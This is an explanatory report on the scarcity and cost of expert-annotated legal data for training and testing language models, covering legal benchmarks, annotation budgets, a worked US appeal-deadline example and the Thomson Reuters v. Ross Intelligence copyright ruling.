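# The scarcity of high-quality legal data and the reliability of language models in law

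## What high-quality legal data is and how language models use it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large quantities of existing writing. Judges, lawyers and members of the public now use these models to look up law, summarise judgments, draft documents and get answers about their own disputes. The quality of those answers depends partly on the legal material used to train the model, and testers can measure that quality only as well as the material they have for checking it allows.

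Legal data comes in three main kinds. The first is raw text, such as statutes, judgments, regulations and contracts, as institutions and parties produce it. The second is expert-labelled text, which legally trained people have marked up, for instance by tagging each sentence of a judgment as fact, reasoning or ruling. The third pairs a legal question with a reference answer, which a lawyer has written or approved and a tester can compare with a model's answer. Expert annotation means the labels, answers and scores that legally trained people add. Raw legal text is plentiful, so complaints that high-quality legal data is scarce are nearly always about annotated material.

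### How much of each there is

According to Free Law Project's *CourtListener Research and Awareness Website*, CourtListener, the organisation's free archive of American court records, holds over 10 million court opinions and tens of millions of other documents from the federal courts. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) collected 132 million documents, mostly from the US government, that developers can train on with little copyright risk. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled about two trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of open text, of which 407 billion are legal, financial and administrative. These totals somewhat overstate the amount of law. The KL3M collection, for example, includes geological surveys and federal food-safety advice.

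Labelled text is much smaller in scale. *HKJudge* (2026), a fairly large example, covers 4,000 Hong Kong criminal judgments with about 292,000 sentence labels.

Sets of questions with expert answers are even smaller. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 413 questions on US law, which 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has 1,042 items, but only 55 are open-ended. *Cloud and On-Premises Deployment of Uzbek Legal RAG via Targeted Retriever Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses 504 question-answer pairs, and legal experts wrote both the question and the answer for 384 of them. *LexRubric* (2026) has 622 real user queries, selected from more than 50,000 and annotated by experts, and 250 questions that experts wrote.

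The 413 reference answers in Legal Research Bench average 536 words each, or about 220,000 words in total. One standard collection of US court opinions contains 13 billion words, about 59,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the shortage of reference answers, because a model needs far fewer worked answers than pages of general text. Still, the imbalance is real, and *Structural Dilemmas and Developmental Pathways of Legal Argument Mining* (Liao, Li and Chen, 2026) reports the same pattern in the automatic extraction of arguments from legal texts.

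Some legal test sets are much bigger. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists LegalBench at about 91,000 samples and LexGLUE at about 235,000. But LexGLUE repackages seven existing datasets, LegalBench draws on 36 separate collections, and both rely mainly on tasks with a fixed correct label. Full answers to open questions, of the sort a client would pay for, are scarce, and each one is expensive because it takes lawyers' time.

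### An appeal deadline, worked through

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper on how to judge legal answers from models, uses an example question that seems to need only a quick lookup. Someone has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs, the US agency that handles veterans' benefits and health care, and the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026. Do they have 30 days to appeal?

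The answer is in Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which the Fourth Circuit reprints as *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026). Paragraph (a)(1)(A) gives a party in a civil case 30 days from the entry of judgment to appeal, with some exceptions. Under one exception, in paragraph (a)(1)(B), every party has 60 days if any party is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued in connection with official duties. The Department is a federal agency, so the period is 60 days. The U.S. Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* (2011) gives the same two periods and traces them to both section 2107 of title 28 of the United States Code and Rule 4.

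Converting the 60 days into a date requires another rule. Under the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 26. Computing and Extending Time* (2026), the count excludes the day of judgment but includes weekends and holidays. If the last day falls on a weekend or holiday, the period continues to the next day that is neither. For a judgment on 1 May 2026, a 30-day period would end on Sunday 31 May, so the deadline would move to Monday 1 June. The 60-day period ends on Tuesday 30 June.

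A user who reads "30 days" on 10 June may therefore give up an appeal that stays open for nearly three more weeks. The reverse mistake, telling someone who lost to a private company that they have 60 days, can be worse. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* describes these periods as jurisdictional, meaning they limit the court's power to hear the appeal at all. Rule 4 allows a short extension only if the party asks for it within 30 days after the deadline and shows excusable neglect or good cause.

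The deadline can also depend on facts the user never mentioned. If someone files certain motions after judgment, such as a timely request for a new trial, the time to appeal starts again for all parties once the court rules on them. Many disputes with the Department also follow a different route. A veteran who loses before the Board of Veterans' Appeals has 120 days to appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, under section 7266 in govinfo's *Title 38—Veterans' Benefits*. A user could naturally describe that loss, too, as losing a federal case against the VA.

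So an expert record of this question has to hold a good deal more than the words "60 days":

| Part of the record | Content for this question |
|---|---|
| Facts | A civil case; the Department is a party; the user lost; no motion has restarted the clock |
| Jurisdiction | US federal law; judgment of a federal district court, as opposed to a decision of the Board of Veterans' Appeals |
| Date | Judgment entered on 1 May 2026; the rules in force at that time |
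| General rule | Rule 4(a)(1)(A): 30 days from entry of judgment |
| Exception, controlling here | Rule 4(a)(1)(B): 60 days when a federal agency is a party |
| Acceptable answers | "No, you have 60 days, until 30 June 2026", citing the exception; or both periods, with the condition that separates them and advice to confirm who the parties are |
| Unacceptable answers | "Yes, 30 days", even with a correct citation of the general rule; a bare suggestion to see a lawyer |

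Taranukhin and Shwartz would add a rating of how much harm a wrong answer could do, with deadlines in the highest tier. They also wrote and labelled three sample answers by hand. The 30-day answer passes checks that its source exists and is on topic, but it fails because the source does not support the advice for this user. The refusal contains nothing false, but they mark it down for leaving out a distinction the law clearly makes. When they replace the Department with a private company, the 30-day answer becomes correct, so an answer key without the facts attached would mislabel one of the two cases.

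### Where the data enters a model's life

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from huge amounts of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words or the next word. Raw legal text is included along with other kinds of text. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach, 2026) measured the effect of additional legal text. The experiment started from ModernBERT, a model for classifying and searching text that had already trained on two trillion tokens, and continued its pretraining on 8.3 million US court opinions with 30% of the tokens hidden.

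The gains were consistent but modest. Scores rose from 65.3 to 67.5 for sorting Supreme Court opinions by issue, and from 74.8 to 76.1 for picking out the correct holding of a case (the point of law it decided). On a much harder task, finding the passage of law relevant to a bar exam question, the first ten results included the right passage for 5.3% of questions, up from 2.6%. Knowledge of terms from the European Court of Human Rights got worse, presumably because all the added text was American. The models that write answers in prose are far larger, and this experiment cannot show what more case law would do for them.

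Pretraining on law probably exposes a model to both paragraphs of Rule 4, along with many loose statements that a civil appeal takes 30 days, but nothing in the raw text links the user's situation to the right paragraph. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task, can supply that link. The examples might be the question about the Department paired with an approved answer, or judgments paired with sentence labels. Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025), in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI*, note that the examples need amount to only a tiny fraction of the original training data, but that only experts can produce them for complex legal tasks. Public documents can supply some examples. Bommarito and colleagues have turned agencies' "frequently asked questions" pages and the definitions in federal regulations into question-answer pairs. These pairs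 are free and official but general, and an agency's page about appeals may well omit the deadline that applies to a particular person's case.

Developers can also train a model using scores for its answers. The scores are based on a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points. A rubric for the appeal question might award points for stating 60 days, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(B) and recognising the Department as a federal agency. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often another language model, known as a model grader. The same kind of rubric can be used for testing or training, and it still depends on expert work. For *LexRubric*, which is a test set, experts wrote each reference answer first and built the rubric from it.

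Retrieval happens later, when a user asks a question. The system searches a collection of legal sources and gives the model the results before it answers. The model does not change, and raw text has a second use here as the material to be searched. The Uzbek system, for example, fetches 50 items from its index for each question. Drozdov and colleagues tested how much access to sources matters, using thirteen models released between February and June 2026. They let each model search the web and CourtListener, then ran it again with no tools and a single attempt. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion in the rubric and its cited sources checked out. Without tools, the share of correct answers fell by 22.5 percentage points on average, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%. Partial credit fell by a similar amount, so the loss goes well beyond failed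 citation checks. Access to legal text clearly helps a great deal, but even with it the best model fell short on more than half of the questions. A search that finds paragraph (A) of Rule 4 but misses paragraph (B) would produce this kind of failure.

The last use of legal data is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic form as pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Testers give the model the inputs and compare its outputs with the desired ones. This is easy for multiple-choice questions, but a paragraph of legal advice needs a lawyer or a model to grade it. A reliable test also needs questions that were not in the model's training data, so an expert answer that a developer has used for training is then of little use for testing.

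### Low reliability and unknown reliability

The usual argument about scarcity is that there are few expert answers for training and testing models, so the models' legal answers are often wrong or have an unknown error rate.

Koenecke and colleagues reason that expert legal judgments are rare in models' training data, and that models generally do worse on material unlike that data. Guha and colleagues point out that lawyers' time is expensive, which keeps evaluations small and lowers their statistical power, the ability to tell a real difference from chance. The expense also encourages benchmark builders to use multiple-choice questions, which show little about whether a model can find a legal principle and apply it to facts.

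The fewer questions a test has, the less precisely it measures a model's pass rate. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 413 questions and a pass rate of 42.9%, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points, as Drozdov and colleagues report. The runner-up, GPT-5.5, scored 40.0% with the same error, so these figures alone are weak evidence of which model is better. Only 22 of the 413 questions concern immigration. A model that passed half of those would have a standard error of almost 11 points, and its true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 29% to 71%, a range too wide to be of much use to someone whose right to stay in the country is at issue.

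Liao and colleagues attribute slow progress in legal argument extraction less to scarce data than to the lack of an agreed way to represent legal arguments in a form that computers can process. If they are right, more labels made under inconsistent schemes would help less than their number would imply. However, they base this view on a literature review, and no experiment has separated the two causes.

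Reliability here means the share of questions in a stated class that a model answers correctly. A model is unreliable on that class if an adequate test shows that it often fails. If no adequate test exists, its reliability is unknown, and the model may in fact be excellent. Claude Opus 4.8's reliability in US legal research is known to be low, at 42.9% under a strict standard. Its reliability on appeal deadlines alone could be nearly perfect or quite poor, and can't be inferred from the overall score.

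In a related distinction, Koenecke and colleagues argue that missing data and poor labels leave legal AI "merely limited", because users will generally notice the gap and allow for it, while unverified output makes it untrustworthy. Expecting users to notice the gap seems too hopeful when they have no legal training. The 30-day answer is fluent and cites a real rule, and nothing in it shows that an exception is missing. Hu and colleagues observe that members of the public often lack the expertise to verify legal advice. A lawyer who reads Rule 4 to the end is much better able to notice the missing exception.

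The two problems also call for different uses of the same scarce answers. Better training or retrieval can raise low reliability, but developers need test questions to measure it. Drozdov and colleagues have published five of their 413 questions and withhold the other 408 to keep them out of training data. This protects the measurement, but it also prevents other developers from learning from those 408 expert answers.

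## Why expert legal answers cost so much to produce

Keeping 408 expert answers private matters more because other groups can't cheaply write their own. Writing them is expensive mainly because one good question takes several qualified people several hours, and the finished answer applies to only one legal system at one date.

### How one question gets made

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi et al., 2026) is a test in which a model interviews a simulated client and then writes a memo of legal advice. One of its 461 cases concerns an injured factory worker in China. The worker signed a settlement with the factory for RMB 4,000 (under $600) on the day of leaving hospital, before anyone had assessed the injury. A later examination found a disability that entitled the worker to much larger statutory benefits. The worker thinks the agreement is invalid because the factory applied pressure. The trial court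 treated the agreement as voluntary. The appeal court accepted neither view and revoked the agreement as grossly unfair, which left the worker to claim the statutory benefits separately.

Someone first has to choose a suitable case. Zhang and colleagues kept only judgments with a complete structure and enough detail for at least eight separate facts. For the client, they chose a party who had lost on at least one point, so that the model would have a mistaken belief to correct. *LexRubric* instead started from real queries and scored them for difficulty, completeness, practical value, legal relevance and answerability. It rewrote unclear queries that raised a worthwhile problem.

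Making legal questions realistic can take extra work. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 850 questions on Chinese law, written using published judgments, consultation records and cases from law firms. Experts then made some of the cases messier by removing important facts, adding irrelevant complaints and having the client use the wrong legal terms, since people often say someone "defrauded" them when the events don't amount to fraud in law. An expert has to work out which facts decide the case before choosing which one to hide, so this step already requires most of the legal analysis.

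How much research the expert still has to do depends on where the question came from. When the source is a judgment, the court has done much of it. For DLawBench, a language model drafted a structured record of each judgment, and legal annotators corrected every field against the original. This presumably saves a lot of time, but it only works for disputes that reached a published decision. A question from a member of the public comes with no judgment, so the expert has to find the governing law and decide which version applies. Some of the drafting tasks in PLAWBENCH deliberately involve both an old statute and a newer one.

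Experts then write the answer. Shi and colleagues required a justification for each step, because reviewers can't check a bare conclusion and graders can't use one to mark reasoning. The DLawBench annotators wrote each fact twice, once as the client believes it, in everyday speech, and once as the court found it, with the reason the client is wrong where the two differ. A case has 12 such pairs on average. The annotators also had to make sure that a competent interviewer could discover each mistake. In the settlement case, the clues include the discharge date and the factory's application for official recognition of the injury, made one day before the signing.

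The expert also has to write a rubric, which is probably harder than it looks. Questions in LexRubric have 19 criteria on average, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Each criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, avoid overlap with the others and make sense without outside material. One question asks who gets paid first from the sale of a car when a repairer is holding it for an unpaid bill, one lender has a registered mortgage over it and another has a later pledge. An answer earns 10 points for the correct order (repairer, mortgage, pledge) and 8 for explaining why the repairer comes first. It earns further points for citing the right articles of the Civil Code and loses points for reversing the order. The expert therefore has to anticipate plausible wrong answers as well as write the right one.

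The order of the reasoning sometimes matters too. In a PLAWBENCH question about copying computer-generated images, a model gets its reasoning points only if it addresses first whether copyright protects the images and then whether anyone infringed it.

Other experts then check the work. For PLAWBENCH, one expert drafted the case and answer, another reviewed them blind, and senior experts settled any remaining dispute. Professors at two universities later audited a random 20% of the questions. For LexRubric, several experts wrote candidate rubrics independently, and reviewers combined them into one. Independent drafting seems more likely to expose disagreement, since a reviewer who starts from someone else's answer may accept its approach. It also costs more, because several experts do the same work.

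A question can be dropped even after it has been reviewed. The LexRubric team had three models of different sizes answer each question, and flagged rubrics that favoured a smaller model or failed to separate good answers from bad. Experts approved repairs to the flagged rubrics, and the team dropped questions that still separated the models poorly. The team had annotated 872 questions, and the finished set has 649. A discarded question may still be legally sound and important to the person who asked it, but it is of little use for ranking models if strong and weak ones answer it equally well.

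### What the reported figures mean

In an early and often-cited estimate, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) valued *CUAD*, their dataset of 510 commercial contracts with important clauses labelled, at over $2 million. They assumed that people read each of the 9,283 pages at least four times, took five to ten minutes per reading and charged $500 an hour.

| Dataset | Who did the work | Reported time or cost | Approximate cost per item |
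|---|---|---|---|
| CUAD: 510 contracts | Law students and lawyers | Makers' estimate of value: over $2 million | $3,900 per contract |
| Shi and colleagues: 850 questions | 39 legal practitioners and PhD candidates | Three hours and over RMB 100 per question | At least $14 |
| *LexRubric*: 872 questions annotated, 649 in the finished set | Legal practitioners and PhD students, three per question | $154,000 in total | $177 per question annotated, or $237 per question in the finished set |

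These figures measure different things, and the CUAD estimate is the furthest from actual spending. Its assumptions imply 3,100 to 6,200 hours of reading, which comes to $1.5 million to $3.1 million at $500 an hour, roughly what a commercial law firm might charge. But law students did much of the labelling, and at $50 an hour the same work would be worth $155,000 to $310,000. Because the dollar figure depends so heavily on the assumed rate, the hours are a better guide to the effort.

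The gap between the two Chinese datasets is more surprising. Both teams hired practitioners and doctoral students who had passed the same national qualifying exam, yet one reports a cost per question about twelve times the other's. This is partly because LexRubric paid three experts for every question, at $44.10 to $73.50 each, but the difference per expert is still about fourfold. Shi and colleagues report paying RMB 100 for three hours, or less than $5 an hour, which seems very low for a qualified lawyer. They describe their pay as consistent with market rates, but RMB 100 is only their minimum, so the true cost may be a good deal higher.

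The cost of an answer therefore depends on the country, but also on the number of people per question and the share of students among them. Students who have passed the bar exam can probably handle a question about the order in which creditors are paid. They may be less reliable on what a court is likely to do in practice, or on which risk a client should hear about first. None of these figures measures how much quality a team gives up by hiring students.

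Hours of expert work are easier to compare across countries than prices. At three hours each, the 850 questions in PLAWBENCH took about 2,550 hours, or 65 hours per expert. LegalHalBench, a test for false statements in legal answers, took over 200 hours of professional review, about the time the PLAWBENCH experts would need for 70 questions.

Writing and reviewing a LexRubric question cost about 40 times as much as having three experts use the finished rubric to score six models' answers to it. The experts scored answers to 50 questions for about $221 in total, or roughly $1.50 per question for each expert. The questions don't stay valid indefinitely or work everywhere, which makes the high initial cost harder to accept.

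### Why higher pay does not end the public shortage

AI companies also hire lawyers to write answers and grade their models' work. Advertisements in 2026 have offered up to $400 an hour. At that rate, a question that takes three hours costs $1,200 before anyone reviews it. An advertised maximum is a poor guide to typical pay, and many of these lawyers presumably earn much less. Still, the top rate suggests that some buyers value a specialist's time at far more than academic projects usually pay.

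Rising pay probably increases the total number of expert answers by drawing more lawyers into the work. But a company that pays $1,200 for an answer has good reasons to keep it private, since publishing it would let competitors train on it for free and make it less reliable as a test. The supply of legal data can therefore grow quickly inside companies while outside researchers, courts and legal aid groups see very little of it. Higher pay may even worsen the public shortage if universities have to compete for the same lawyers.

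Companies sometimes publish the legal data they pay for. Staff at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, co-wrote DLawBench, PLAWBENCH and LexRubric, all of which are public. They are useful, but together they contain fewer than 2,000 questions or cases, and all three are tests, not large training sets.

### One legal system, one date

A correct answer about Chinese inheritance law is almost useless in a Japanese inheritance dispute, even when translated, because the law differs. Shi and colleagues therefore restricted their questions to Chinese law, accepting that this made their test more realistic but less general. Zhang and colleagues covered both Chinese and US law, so they needed separate sources, guidelines in two languages, and annotators who could review one or both systems. They divided each country's law into ten fields, so their 461 cases average 23 per field in each country.

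A US test set with 100 questions in each of ten fields, for federal law and for each of the 50 states, would need 51,000 questions. At LexRubric's $177 each, they would cost about $9 million, nearly 60 times what that project spent on annotation. At three hours per question and $100 an hour, they would cost about $15 million. This overstates the need somewhat, since federal law governs nearly all of some fields, such as immigration, and many state rules are similar. However, a lawyer would have to confirm that the rules match before reusing an answer. A large AI company could easily pay such a sum, but a university research group almost certainly could not.

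Public datasets in the US tend to avoid this cost by using material from federal courts, as DLawBench does for its US cases. For *BRIEFME*, Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used briefs, the written arguments that lawyers file with a court, from US Supreme Court cases. They chose that court partly because its documents are free, while records from many other courts require per-page fees or expensive subscriptions. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court doesn't decide questions of pure state law and hears few ordinary contract disputes. State law also governs most evictions and divorces in the US, so free federal material leaves out much of what the public is likely to ask about.

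The law also changes, so an answer that was correct when an expert wrote it can become wrong. In *JBE-QA*, Cao, Nishino and colleagues (2025) turned the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exams from 2015 to 2024 into 3,464 true-or-false statements on the Civil Code, the Penal Code and the Constitution. The Ministry of Justice publishes the exams, so the team got thousands of expert-written questions without paying anyone to write them. But Cao and colleagues warn that some of the answers may stop matching the law as the legislature revises it.

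The correct answer to one of their statements depends on a single provision, Article 115 of Japan's Penal Code. A man who lives alone burns down his own insured house to collect the insurance, and endangers the public. The models had to decide whether he is guilty of burning an uninhabited building that belongs to someone else. The correct answer is yes, because Japanese courts treat a building as uninhabited if nobody but the arsonist lives there, and Article 115 treats an owner who burns insured property as if it belonged to another person. None of the 26 models tested got this right. If the legislature repealed Article 115, the correct answer would change to no, but the dataset would still contain yes. A model would then gain the point by repeating the old law it had memorised and lose it by applying the current law.

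This may already affect some questions. Japan lowered its age of majority from 20 to 18 in April 2022, partway through the period these exams cover. The stored answer to an older question about a contract signed by a 19-year-old could now be wrong. The dataset records the year of each exam, but Cao and colleagues did not include it in their prompts, so the models had no way to determine which version of the law a question was based on.

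Finding an outdated answer takes more work than correcting it, which may take only a few minutes, because somebody has to compare each revision with every question it might affect. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of the 3,464 statements, a full check would take about 577 hours. Links between questions and the provisions they rely on would make this much quicker, but experts would have to record those links, and a new court decision can change an answer without altering any statute. Cao and colleagues suggest that an automatic updating system would be ideal, but they have not built one.

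### How tight budgets shape the tests

Japan's bar exam also has an essay section, which is closer to a lawyer's work. Cao and colleagues left it out because essays are difficult to evaluate even with human experts. Their dataset is large and any computer can score it in seconds, but like other multiple-choice tests, it shows little about applying the law to facts.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of their 461 cases four times, keeping the facts the same but varying the client's personality from cooperative to hostile, which produced 1,844 consultations. This is a good way to learn how a client's manner affects a model, but the repeated versions add no new law, so they can't count as four independent legal questions.

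Cost may also help explain the balance of tasks in PLAWBENCH. Of its 850 questions, 750 involve analysing a fairly clear set of facts, while only 60 involve questioning a confused client and 40 involve drafting a legal document. The drafting prompts are nearly four times as long as those for case analysis, and each drafting task has about 23 scoring criteria, compared with 14 for case analysis. Shi and colleagues don't attribute the imbalance to cost, but one would expect it if the most realistic tasks also took the most work.

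BRIEFME's reference answers were free because they came from existing legal briefs. Lawyers divide a brief into sections and give each one a heading that states its argument. Woo and colleagues removed these headings and asked models to write them from the text of the section, or to fill in one missing from the table of contents. The lawyer's own heading served as the reference answer. This produced more than 29,000 examples, which would have cost more than $5 million to commission at $177 each. But the lawyers wrote the headings for particular cases and did not intend them as a standard. A model used to grade the headings rated many as mediocre, and the team discarded about 43% of the examples for the first task and 22% for the second.

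Grading the models' own headings was a bigger problem. Woo and colleagues write that ideally a few legal experts would rate every response, but they call this "infeasible under most researchers' budgets (including ours)". Their main results cover 14 model set-ups on each task, and roughly 2,300 test examples remained after filtering, so there were more than 30,000 headings to grade. Three experts spending five minutes each on every heading would need about 8,000 hours in total, more than three times the labour that went into all of PLAWBENCH.

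They used a model grader instead, and hired legal experts only for small studies to check it. The experts often disagreed with one another, and some gave reasons so generic or irrelevant that the team suspected them of using AI tools. One of the paper's authors, who had relevant training, then scored the ratings without knowing which came from the model. On the first task, the model's ratings received an average score of 4.6 out of 5, while the human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. This is one person's judgment on a small sample, so it is weak evidence that the model grades better than lawyers in general. It does suggest that a budget for expert ratings has to include someone qualified to check the raters.

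## Why the expert legal answers that already exist are mostly out of reach

Collecting answers that lawyers have already written should be cheaper than commissioning new ones. The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. If each answered one question a week in writing, they would produce some 65 million answers a year. Hardly any of these reach a dataset. Most stay in law firms' files because lawyers owe their clients confidentiality. Legal publishers own much other expert work, courts make many of lawyers' filings hard to collect, and AI companies tend not to share the answers they pay for.

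### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

A dispute over publishers' legal questions and answers led to what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first US appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Fair use is a defence that permits some copying without a licence.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription service for legal research. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of one point of law in a judgment. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) appeal opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the editors' instructions are to keep a headnote to 800 characters where possible and generally follow the court's language, but the headnote must make sense to someone who hasn't read the judgment. Clicking on a headnote takes the user to the passage it summarises. A headnote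 and its linked passage are therefore very close to a question paired with an expert-approved answer, but the pairing belongs to Westlaw, even though the judgments are public.

Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would take a lawyer's question in plain English and return relevant passages from about ten million judgments. The system wrote no text of its own. To learn which passages answer which questions, it needed many examples of good and bad matches. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused because Ross was a competitor.

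Ross then bought about 25,000 "Bulk Memos" from LegalEase Solutions. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, so the set had between 100,000 and 150,000 labelled passages. The drafters marked each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, though LegalEase had told them not to simply copy and paste the headnotes. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. In many cases, then, both the question and the best answer came from Westlaw's editors.

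The real memos are under seal, so the trial judge made up an example. In it, the headnote defines originality, "for copyright purposes", to mean that a work was independently created and has some minimal creativity. The matching memo question is whether originality for copyright purposes means exactly that. The underlying Supreme Court opinion makes the same point in noticeably different words.

### How the courts ruled

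The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled on the main issues twice. In his first ruling, which Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) dates to September 2023, he left most of them to a jury. He thought that a headnote's originality depended on how much its text overlapped with the judgment, and that Ross's use might be transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Shortly before the trial was due to start in August 2024, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and invited new arguments.

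In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) then changed his mind on both points. Copyright requires only minimal creativity, and he now found it in the choice of which words to keep. He compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by choosing what to cut from an unprotected block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes a judgment word for word is original.

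He then compared 2,830 headnotes, one by one, with the memo questions and the judgments. For 2,243 of them, the question was so close to the headnote, and so different from the judgment, that he thought no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. Those 2,243 were about a tenth of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of copying. He left the others for trial, along with whether some of the copyrights had expired.

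Ross's main defence was fair use, which US courts assess using four factors. Bibas found that two factors favoured each side, but he gave the most weight to the fourth.

| Factor | Which side it favoured | Bibas's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross copied commercially, to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the copied work | Ross | Headnotes take editorial judgment but are much less creative than a novel |
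| Amount used | Ross | Ross's users saw passages from judgments, never the headnotes |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and the copying could harm a potential market for legal training data |

Ross argued that it had copied only at an intermediate step, when it turned the headnotes into numerical data for training, and courts had allowed intermediate copying in several software cases. Bibas replied that those cases concerned computer code, and that the copying had been necessary to reach ideas or functions that nobody owned. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have had questions written from the judgments instead.

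Bibas's reasoning on the fourth factor seems somewhat circular. Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, yet he counted possible harm to a market for such licences against Ross. He reasoned that potential markets count too, and that Ross had to prove this one did not exist or would not be harmed. In practice, a publisher can refuse to license its expert data to a competitor and still cite harm to the licensing market when it sues.

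The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Ross in the appeal, together with library associations and the Internet Archive. So did a group of newer legal research companies, under the name Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). The Third Circuit's (2026) transcript of the June hearing shows Ross's lawyer relying heavily on the court's ruling two months earlier in favour of UpCodes, in a case about privately written standards that had become part of the law. Reed Smith's *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* explains that result by the public's interest in reading the laws that bind them, and warns that it does not give general permission for AI training. The comparison probably doesn't help Ross much, because headnotes bind nobody and the judgments they summarise are free to read.

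On 29 September 2026, three Third Circuit judges unanimously ruled for Thomson Reuters. Ross no longer disputed that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for the copying, so only originality and fair use remained at issue. Judge Montgomery-Reeves treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court found the headnotes original because editors chose which issue each would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point concisely and accurately. It found that using them for training was "minimally transformative at best" because the trained system did the same job as Westlaw. This was hard for Ross to deny, since it had run advertisements comparing itself directly with Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

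### The dispute over the ruling

The main objection concerns merger, the rule that copyright does not protect a way of expressing an idea if there are very few ways to express it. Otherwise, whoever wrote the sentence first would in effect own the idea. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen writes that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. The merger argument has some force for headnotes in general, because an editor who has to be brief, accurate and close to the court's language has few ways to word one.

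Bibas rejected the argument because a point of law can be put in many ways. His comparison gives this some support. All 2,243 headnotes were worded quite differently from the judgment, so each point could be stated in at least two ways. This doesn't settle the matter, because merger can also apply when there are a few alternatives. The argument looks stronger for headnotes that nearly repeat the judgment. Bibas did not rule for Thomson Reuters on any that copied it word for word.

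In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) welcomes the fair use analysis and expects it to matter well beyond search engines. He wrote the piece for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners. The opinion gives some support for his expectation, because the judges looked beyond the training step to the purpose of the finished product, and a court could do the same with a chatbot.

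But there are good reasons to doubt that the result would carry over. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's system generated no text, that headnotes involve fairly little creativity, and that Ross competed with Westlaw more directly than the defendants in the larger AI lawsuits compete with the owners of the works they copied. Although a general chatbot is a weak substitute for Westlaw, a legal research product built on the same model could be a close one, so companies that sell AI to lawyers have more reason to worry than general developers do.

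Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports. In October it had requested until 3 November to file, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

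### Writing questions from public judgments

Developers can still make this kind of data without Westlaw. Nobody owns the text of US judgments, and Bibas wrote that Ross itself could have created everything it needed or paid LegalEase to do so lawfully. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports that Thomson Reuters made the same point on appeal, since Ross already had the judgments.

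The difficulty is the cost. If a lawyer needed one hour to read a judgment, write a question and label the passages, 25,000 memos would take 25,000 hours, about ten times the labour that went into PLAWBENCH. At $50 an hour, that is $1.25 million. One hour is only a guess, but headnotes clearly saved LegalEase's drafters time. The appeal opinion quotes a description of them as "an easy way" to frame questions.

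A developer who takes this route could still end up with questions that resemble headnotes, because both summarise the same judgments. Infringement requires actual copying, not just resemblance, but Bibas accepted access to Westlaw plus similar wording as evidence of copying. The safest approach is presumably to hire drafters who work without Westlaw and to record which passage of the judgment each question came from.

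The judges also did not rule on whether someone may reuse only the link between a point of law and the passage that supports it, because they compared the wording of questions and headnotes. That link may be more useful than the wording for training a search engine. They did not address the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics, because Ross never challenged the index's originality in its appeal briefs. A university that built a free test set from headnotes would have a better fair use argument than Ross, since it would not be selling a rival to Westlaw. It might still break its subscription contract, and Thomson Reuters sued Ross for interfering with contracts as well as for infringement.

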